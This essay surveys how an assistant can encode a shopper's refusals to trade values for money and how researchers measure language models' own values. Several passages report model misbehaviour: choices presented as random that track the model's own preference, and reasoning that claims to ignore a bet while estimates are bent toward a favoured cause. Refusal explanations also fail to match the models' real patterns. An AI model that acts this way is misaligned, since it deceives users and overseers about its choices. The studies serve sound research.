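A statistician can still produce a single figure by assuming a shape for the distribution of prices. With an exponential distribution, the best estimate of the mean is the sum of all five amounts, counting Ana's as 100, divided by the number of people who named a price. This gives 200/4, or 50 euros. With a Pareto distribution, which has a longer tail and is often used to model large fortunes, the best fit to the same answers has an infinite mean. Five answers are too few to determine which shape is right, and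 even thousands would provide little information about prices above the highest offer.

The median works like a vote. Three of the five people would accept 35 euros, so the switch goes ahead. The result would be the same if the neighbour who said 40 had said 4,000, so the median discards most of the information the group collected about how strongly people feel.

The group may be able to avoid the decision by splitting the order. If Ana keeps her uncaged eggs and her neighbours switch, they save 140 euros between them and give up something they value at 100 euros. This would satisfy Ana if her rule is about what she buys, but not if she cares about the hens that supply her neighbours.

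### Constraints, priorities and words

When the assistant shops for Ana alone, it has nothing to average, but it still has to represent her refusal in its objective. Suppose the shop charges 2 euros for eggs from caged hens, 5 for eggs from uncaged hens, and 60 for eggs from uncaged hens with slightly more space.

If the assistant sets w1 at 100 euros, it buys the 5-euro carton. It would also buy caged eggs if they were more than 100 euros cheaper, a trade Ana has never agreed to.

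A constraint forbids some orders and lets the assistant choose the best of the rest. With a constraint against caged eggs, it buys the 5-euro carton however cheap the caged eggs are. Under strict priority, it buys the 60-euro carton, because any gain for hens outranks any amount of money. If Ana refuses discounts on caged eggs but doesn't spend all she has on hens, the constraint describes her better than strict priority does.

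If every carton has a one-in-a-million chance of being mislabelled, a constraint against any risk of caged eggs would stop the assistant from buying eggs. The assistant can use Ana's answers about small risks to set a limit instead, such as 1 in 100,000. Two constraints can also conflict. If every carton in the shop breaks at least one of them, the assistant has to buy nothing or find out which constraint matters more to her.

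The assistant can also record her answer in words: "Ana won't buy caged eggs to save money, but she would do it to get many more hens out of cages." This preserves an exception that a number or a simple constraint would lose. But someone has to interpret the sentence whenever a new case comes up.

I think the reason for the refusal should determine how the assistant codes it. If Ana's price is above the highest offer, the assistant should code it as "at least 100". If she has a rule about her own acts, it should treat that rule as a constraint on its purchases and estimate her concern for hens from other evidence. If the offer of money offended her, it should record her answer in words and use comparisons that don't involve money. If she was bargaining or hadn't thought about it, it should ask again before coding her answer. When it can't tell which reason applies, it can work out the best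 order under each plausible coding, act if the orders match, and ask Ana if they don't.

### Using reasons as well as choices

To follow that advice, the assistant needs to know why Ana chose as she did. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) propose learning values from people's actions and the justifications they give for them. Their framework identifies which values matter in a given setting, estimates how each person prioritises them, and combines the results for the group. They mention a method by Siebert and colleagues that uses survey choices and written motivations, giving priority to the values people express in the motivations. Unlike her receipts, a short explanation from Ana could show whether she buys uncaged eggs for the hens or for the taste.

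Liscio and colleagues illustrate the framework with an imaginary online debate about COVID-19 rules. A participant named Amber has a software agent, which finds that its estimate of her values differs sharply from its estimate of society's. The list of values may omit something she cares about, the agent may have misread her behaviour, or Amber may dispute that she differs from society. The agent can investigate by asking her to justify a particular vote. This seems more useful than asking her to rank her values in general, because it gives her something specific to explain. But the paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiment. Researchers in this field also typically represent a person's priorities as a ranking, from which the assistant could learn that Ana puts hens above money but not whether to spend 2 euros or 200 on them.

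The third step raises the problem of the five neighbours again. Liscio and colleagues contrast a utilitarian consensus, which stays close to the majority, with an egalitarian one, which minimises the distance to whoever is furthest away. If we count Ana's refusal as 100 and measure distance in euros, the utilitarian figure is the median, 30, which has the smallest total distance to the five answers. The egalitarian figure is 55, halfway between 10 and 100. If Ana's recorded price were 200, the utilitarian figure would stay at 30 but the egalitarian one would rise to 105. The egalitarian rule protects people with unusual values, but one exaggerated answer can distort it badly, as Liscio and colleagues warn.

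### Learning several objectives at once

The assistant could also keep the values separate instead of merging everyone's answers into one score. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a program that learns one reward function for each value and a set of weights for each group of similar people. It learns both from people's judgments about which of two behaviours is better for a particular value and which they prefer overall.

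The program alternates between assigning people to groups and improving each group's weights. It also learns how to act for each group, and collects further comparisons of behaviour it has tried. These comparisons matter because a reward function that fits the original ones may still fail when a machine starts to pursue it. A version without the further comparisons produced much worse behaviour in both tests.

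In one test, 15 simulated firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs, using five different sets of weights. The program found four or five groups and matched 97% of the firefighters' overall preferences on new comparisons, while an existing method matched 92%. In the other test, 28 simulated agents weighed a car's progress against safety and comfort, using 14 sets of weights. The program found only four to six groups and matched 91% of the agents' preferences, compared with 89% for the existing method.

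Groups would help with the five neighbours, because the program could give Ana her own weights without changing the others'. But if it had to limit the number of groups, it might put her with whoever had weights closest to hers. The weights must also be strictly between 0 and 1, so the model can't represent strict priority. All the agents in these tests were simulated and had exactly the kind of weights the program looks for, so none of them could refuse every trade. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave non-linear and context-dependent values to future work.

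### A graph of values in words

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use no weights. They recruited 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and politics, and asked each how a chatbot should answer one of three contentious questions. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from the parent of a boy who wouldn't do his homework, and the third was about what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

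The language model GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they pay attention to when making such choices. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of these considerations that the participant could edit. If someone began with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what the slogan was meant to protect. Ana's card might mention whether hens can move freely and whether she would be comfortable visiting the farm. These details would guide an assistant better than the phrase "animal welfare".

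Participants next read stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and voted on whether each person had become wiser. If most voters agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. They call the result a moral graph. They identified the leading values with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. If people judge B wiser than A, and others judge C wiser than B, both judgements raise C's score.

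The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the median participant finished in 15 minutes. Most participants (89%) thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The value that women with experience of the abortion question expressed most often rose towards the top as more votes came in, although nobody had programmed in extra weight for their views.

These results are encouraging evidence that people accept the procedure, but GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, which may have led people to agree. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also found that participants endorsed values from the other questions as often as values from their own question (38% in both cases), and take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. It could equally mean that many of the cards were so general that they fit questions as different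 as abortion and homework.

The graph's arrows show which of two values is wiser, but not how much of one to give up for the other. The graph could record that attending to the hens' lives is wiser than attending to price alone, but Ana's assistant would still not know what premium to pay. The researchers also left about 4% of conflicts unresolved to allow the model discretion, and they ignored the arrows in small circles formed by the votes. They have no general method for such circles and suggest voting or separate models for different people.

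### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to satisfying preferences as a goal. A preference records that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a machine that learns only the preferences will often make mistakes in new situations. For example, if Ana prefers cage-free eggs because she dislikes cruelty, she may also object to how a farm treats its cows, but she probably won't if she prefers the eggs for their taste.

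Their second argument is that people sometimes have no ranking to discover. They give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Perhaps neither option is better, and they aren't equally good either. Giving each option a single score can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

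A traditional reply is that gaps in a person's ranking make them easy to exploit. Suppose Ana can't rank an uncaged carton against a low-carbon one. A trader could persuade her to swap the first for the second, and then the second for an uncaged carton that costs a euro more, leaving her a euro worse off. But she can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use arguments like this to deny that a rational agent needs a complete ranking.

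Preferences also change, and a machine that tries to satisfy them may have an incentive to change them. An assistant that scores well whenever Ana is satisfied could steer her towards products that are easy to supply. People can also come to accept little because they have been unable to get more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want machines to follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards.

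They still think a single learned score can be appropriate for a limited task without sharp moral dilemmas, and give buying groceries as an example. Ana's weights are therefore fairly safe to use for most of her shopping, but may not apply to her donations or vote. Her refusal to buy caged eggs is a harder case because it brings a moral dilemma into grocery shopping.

Changing the target still doesn't remove the conflict. A good assistant presumably respects Ana's values and doesn't waste her money, so it has to decide whether an extra 2 euros is too much. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly accept this. In their model of human decisions, a person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then combines the evaluations where possible, and then acts. The second step can use weights, constraints or strict priority, and it can leave some options unranked. But at the third step the assistant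 has to choose what to buy, and leaving out the eggs is also a choice.

The assistant can often ask Ana, but constant questions would defeat the purpose of having it. Suppose it believes that w1 is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 4 euros. At a premium of 2.50 euros, buying the uncaged eggs gains her 50 cents on average. If the assistant knew her exact weight, it would buy them only when w1 was above 2.50, and the average gain would rise to about 56 cents. Asking is worth only the extra 6 cents, so the assistant should buy the eggs without asking. At a premium of 3 euros, buying gains her nothing on average, but knowing her weight would gain her 25 cents, so a quick question may be worthwhile.

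This calculation doesn't work for a refusal, because a refusal puts no upper limit on w1, and w1 may not exist. The assistant should ask Ana before buying anything she has refused to buy at any price.

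## Measuring the values of language models

Ana's assistant is probably a language model, and its own preferences may get mixed up with hers. Suppose it has to guess from a few receipts whether Ana's limit for uncaged eggs is 2 euros or 4. If the model itself tends to favour hens, its guess may drift towards 4. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a similar bias when they asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had preferred in a separate conversation, and usually presented the choice as random. So a careful developer should measure the model's values as well as Ana's. (Here a model prefers one thing to another if it tends to choose it. That leaves open whether it feels anything.)

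### Two rankings of the same values

Researchers get a model's stated ranking by asking it to compare values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and ranking the values by how many comparisons each wins. They get its revealed ranking by giving it dilemmas in which each action serves different values, and counting how often its choices favour each value. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues built materials for this, with 16 values taken from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI had published.

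The usual score for agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values, then

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. If a model ranks four values 1, 2, 3, 4 in the abstract and 2, 1, 4, 3 in its choices, each value has moved one place and ρ is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. ρ does not measure how much more one value weighs than the next.

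Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared how often a model endorses a principle with how often its choices follow it. They estimated endorsement with 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, each paraphrased ten times. They then measured how often the model followed the same principle in specific scenarios. If a model endorses a principle 90% of the time and follows it 50% of the time, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 deviated less than Gemini on moral questions (0.24 against 0.42) and more on questions about reciprocity (0.62 against 0.29).

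They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises a model more for abandoning a principle it had endorsed almost every time. A fall from 90% to 50% scores 0.51, while an equally large fall from 70% to 30% scores 0.34. GPT-4.1 looks considerably worse than Gemini on this measure, at 0.70 against 0.42.

Some of these deviations may be consistent and reveal how heavily a model weighs one consideration against another. Suppose a self-driving car can save five pedestrians by hitting one other person in one scenario, and by hitting two in another. A model that swerves only in the first may count a death it causes as between 2.5 and 5 times as bad as one it allows.

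In other cases, the general question and the scenario are about different things. One general question is whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner. The scenario casts the model as Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, and asks which of two women he likes. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to this kind of role-play, and to treating a model's choice of "she" or "he" for a nurse as gender bias when the model has to pick one.

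### Letting the model answer "depends"

Forced choices make an indifferent model seem to have a preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 24 models with and without two extra answers, "equal preference" and "depends". They used Chiu's 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas, and left the neutral answers out of the rankings.

Allowing neutral answers only in the abstract comparisons made the rankings agree much more. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models.

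The rise makes sense because the models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract comparisons, leaving only those on which they had a definite view. The fall probably has more to do with missing data. Some Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma. The researchers excluded models only if they were neutral more than 99% of the time, and a model at that threshold would have just 30 dilemmas left to rank 16 values. With so few, a correlation near zero doesn't show that a model acts against its stated values.

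More capable models agreed with themselves more when only the abstract comparisons had neutral options (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), but there was no significant relationship in the other two conditions. An assistant that has to buy something faces forced choices, and stated rankings that leave out weak preferences seem to predict these best. The "depends" answers are still worth keeping, because they show where the model needs more information about Ana.

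Dilemmas with two options also differ from ordinary conversations. Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, built a program that writes scenarios in which two values conflict, sends the model a message from a simulated user, and evaluates its free-text reply. The models gave less support to protective values such as harmlessness, and more to personal ones such as the user's autonomy, in these replies than in their multiple-choice answers. A developer who tested Ana's assistant only with multiple-choice questions might expect it to be more cautious than it is.

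Liu and colleagues also put a detailed order of values into the model's instructions, which improved alignment with the target ranking by 14%. When Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of the 16 values, agreement rarely improved, and it fell for the Claude models. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the number of values matters, since Liu and colleagues' method gained about 23% with a set of three values but only 4% with a set of six. A short list of Ana's priorities may therefore work better than a complete one.

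### Fitting weights to a model's decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated weights from medical decisions. A model read about a patient and could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are:

- diagnosing it: (1 − p) · cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out: p · cost of a missed illness
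- deferring: cost of deferral

Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. The model should rule out the illness when its probability, p, is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. A researcher who sees where a model switches between these decisions can work out the ratios between the losses. But this requires knowing p, because a model may rule out an illness either because it assigns it a low probability or because it puts little weight on missing it. The researchers therefore asked the model for its probability separately, then found the losses that best explained its decisions, allowing for some randomness.

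They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often its decisions matched what each set of costs implied, across four medical problems:

| Model | Costs it reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
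| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time on some problems, which is an easy pattern to match. Still, if a model's decisions fit its own account only 24% of the time, that account is poor evidence of how much its values weigh.

The last column is more surprising. Repeating a model's own probability to it added no evidence about the patient, but the model became more decisive, as if the cost it assigned to deferring had risen. So the weights depend on the prompt as well as the model. When the prompt specified which costs to use, the fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction but often fell short or went too far. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in a quarter of cases. A developer who tells Ana's assistant that w1 is 3 euros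 should check that its choices reflect that value.

The prices inferred from models' choices are just as sensitive to the prompt. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between 240 pairs of hotel rooms for a user the models knew nothing about. The researchers inferred that Llama 3.3 70B would pay 1,874 Hong Kong dollars for access to the hotel's club, GPT-4o 1,349 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 849. People in an earlier study would pay 437. When the researchers cut a clause about the club's breakfast and cocktails, Llama's figure fell to 864. An egg producer might be able to raise what Ana's assistant will pay by writing a longer label.

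When the user was on a business trip at the company's expense, Gemini's estimated price for the club rose to 92,562 dollars. But the rooms cost between 1,600 and 3,200 dollars, so no choice could save more than 1,600. The estimate extrapolates far beyond any offer, like a precise price for Ana after she has refused 100 euros. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheapest room, as if saving money had strict priority over comfort, and the researchers couldn't estimate any prices.

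### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known estimates of how much language models' values weigh come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, showed each pair in both orders, and fitted a score to each outcome. Larger models had more coherent preferences. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

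To get exchange rates, they varied the quantities and fitted a curve for each good:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

Setting two such curves equal shows how many units of one good are worth as much as a given number of units of the other. By this method, GPT-4o would give up about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life, although it may deny preferring either if asked directly.

A small preference can produce a large exchange rate. Suppose two goods have the same a, and their values of b differ by 0.5, so the exchange rate is e^(0.5/a). If a is 1, the rate is 1.6, but if a is 0.2, it is about 12. A model with an a of 0.2 has the same preference between the two groups at equal numbers as a model with an a of 1. But its choices depend less on numbers, so it takes far more lives on one side to cancel that preference. Baron found people similarly insensitive to quantity, but we wouldn't conclude from this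 that they value one wilderness area almost as much as 57.

The forced choices may add to the problem, since many models choose "equal" or "depends" when those options are offered. The direction of the preferences is better supported than their size. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that other models also ranked lives in sub-Saharan Africa well above lives in Western Europe. Claims that a model values one person as much as ten others need much more evidence.

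### What would a model gain from a payment?

In the random-price method, Ana tells the truth because she could lose money or eggs by lying. A payment motivates only an agent that gains from it. If a researcher tells a language model that it has won 3 dollars, the model has nowhere to spend them, and usually nothing happens as a result.

A language model might give the answer that auction theory recommends because its training data include explanations of auctions. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) compares models with people as bidders. However, if the instructions specify what an item is worth to the model, a truthful bid shows that the model can follow the rules but doesn't reveal what it values.

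*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had each of 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one it chose, so the choice had a consequence. When the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models usually took the shorter one more often if the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as writing crossword clues. This suggests that they weren't just avoiding length. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimate that models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time.

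Wang and colleagues call this design incentive-compatible, and they criticise Gu and colleagues for using only imaginary choices. The design does give choices consequences. But a model that is indifferent between sorting words and writing clues loses nothing by answering falsely. For that model, the procedure is incentive-compatible only trivially, as a question with no consequences would be. Habit could also explain some choices. On one set of questions, six of the 20 models strongly favoured whichever option was listed first, or whichever was listed second.

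A stricter test is whether a model will work harder for an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first had seven models rank outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the outcome:

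| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 77% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 41% |

The models could clearly write better or worse, but their own rankings made almost no difference. The 95% confidence interval was 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average benefit is small. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, got similar results with five models and 72 possible recipients of donations. The models' preferences almost perfectly predicted which recipients they would advise a user to support (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). But when correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, only two models were more accurate for recipients they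 preferred, and the effect was small. There was no sign of an effect on more complex tasks.

But stakes can have a large effect on the content of an answer. Betley and colleagues asked models for the most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below, or the reverse. The threshold was the model's median estimate without a bet, so a model that ignored the bet would have favored the good cause about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored it about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%. Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet while they revised their estimates until the good cause won.

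The bet isn't incentive-compatible for anyone who cares about the donation, and the models' answers shifted in the direction we would expect if the models cared about it. This is better evidence that an outcome can motivate a model than a choice between two descriptions is. It also shows that stakes offered carelessly can make a model's answers less truthful.

The bet worked when the writing competition didn't because changing an estimate takes no extra skill, and the models could tell from the threshold exactly which answers would help. The bet also contrasted a good cause with a bad one, whereas most of the competition's outcomes were good to some degree. The models did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, so perhaps they respond to the difference between good and harmful outcomes but not to the finer rankings behind the exchange rates. But the bias isn't purely moral,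 since it was at or near its highest when the only stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked.

Weights measured with questionnaires may not carry over to other settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in standard preference questions than in strategic games.

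None of these experiments had a model state a limit under the random-price method, but researchers could adapt Wang and colleagues' tasks to do so. A model might state the largest number of words it would sort to avoid answering an obscene question. A computer would then draw a number at random, and the model would sort that many words if the number was within its limit and answer the question otherwise. The limit would give a trade-off rate between avoiding the question and work the model can actually do. Researchers would still need to show that the model's choices depend on the amount of work.

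### Reading a model's refusal

When Ana refuses every price, she may be following a rule of her own. A model may refuse because its developer trained it to follow a rule, because it puts a large weight on avoiding some outcome, or because the question is too unclear to answer.

In the donation study, Slama and colleagues repeated each request up to 100 times until the model recommended one of two recipients. All five models refused more often when they liked the recipients less. A model that strictly followed a rule of neutrality would refuse equally often for every recipient, so preferences seem to affect how often the models apply the rule. However, the less-preferred recipients may also have been more controversial, in which case a rule against taking sides on controversial subjects could explain the pattern. One model made no recommendation in 100 attempts in 37% of cases. The researchers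 counted these as 101, which creates the same problem as counting Ana's refusal as 100 euros.

The models' explanations weren't a reliable guide either. For three of the models, the explanation that the decision was a personal one for the user appeared in 51% to 61% of refusals involving the least-preferred recipients and 96% to 99% of those involving the most-preferred, although the decision was equally personal in both cases.

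*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives an example in which the question may have been unclear. The model gpt-oss-120B took part in a classic experiment on favouritism between arbitrary groups. When the groups came from coin flips, it refused 19% of the time, but only 10% when the prompt named the experiment, perhaps because the name made it clear that the task was harmless. When the groups were named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky, naming the experiment had the opposite effect, and refusals rose from 14% to 24%. Giving the model a personality, whether agreeable or disagreeable, reduced that 24% to about 2%. A human commitment would hardly disappear because someone asked its holder to act disagreeable. (The researchers' software had at first recorded refusals as unreadable answers, because it didn't recognise curly apostrophes.)

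To find out why a model refused to answer, a researcher can first clarify the question by explaining what the answer is for, supplying any missing probability, and allowing "equal" and "depends" as answers. If the model then answers, its refusal probably didn't reflect a strong value. This is likely true of the models Yamin and colleagues studied, which deferred less once they were given a probability.

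If the model still refuses, the researcher can vary the stakes and the wording separately. Suppose it won't help a user choose between caged eggs and a more expensive carton. If it refuses less often as the saving grows or the number of hens shrinks, it is probably weighing the saving against the number of hens. If changing these amounts has no effect, but replacing the word "caged" with a plain description of the farm changes how often it refuses, it is probably following a trained rule that depends on the word.

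Making refusal one of the options also helps. *do llms have stable preferences* describes ratings in which doing nothing scores zero, as in Anthropic's tests of Claude 4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model would choose a task rated −2 over doing nothing about 12% of the time. If the model chooses the task more often when it comes with something the model likes, its reluctance can be outweighed. If nothing the researcher adds makes a difference, the model is more likely to be following a rule, although the researcher may not have tried the right addition.

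Researchers can also look inside a model in far more detail than they could look inside Ana. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* identifies a direction in the internal activity of two models that tracks their choices between tasks, even as different prompts change those choices. If refusals became more common as activity moved along this direction, that would be evidence of a weight. Researchers could also suppress the activity that produces refusals and see whether the remaining choices follow a consistent trade-off. Because this might also change the model's preferences, they should check that the choices it was already willing to make stay the same. Comparing versions of the model from before and after safety training would show more directly whether training added a rule, but outside researchers often can't access the earlier version.

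Researchers can also put the same model in every experimental group, which they can't do with Ana, because a model can start each conversation without any memory of the others. They could test it when its choice is certain to take effect and when it has a one-in-ten chance, both in private and in front of an audience. They would have to keep their word about the probabilities, because later models may learn from the published paper whether they did.
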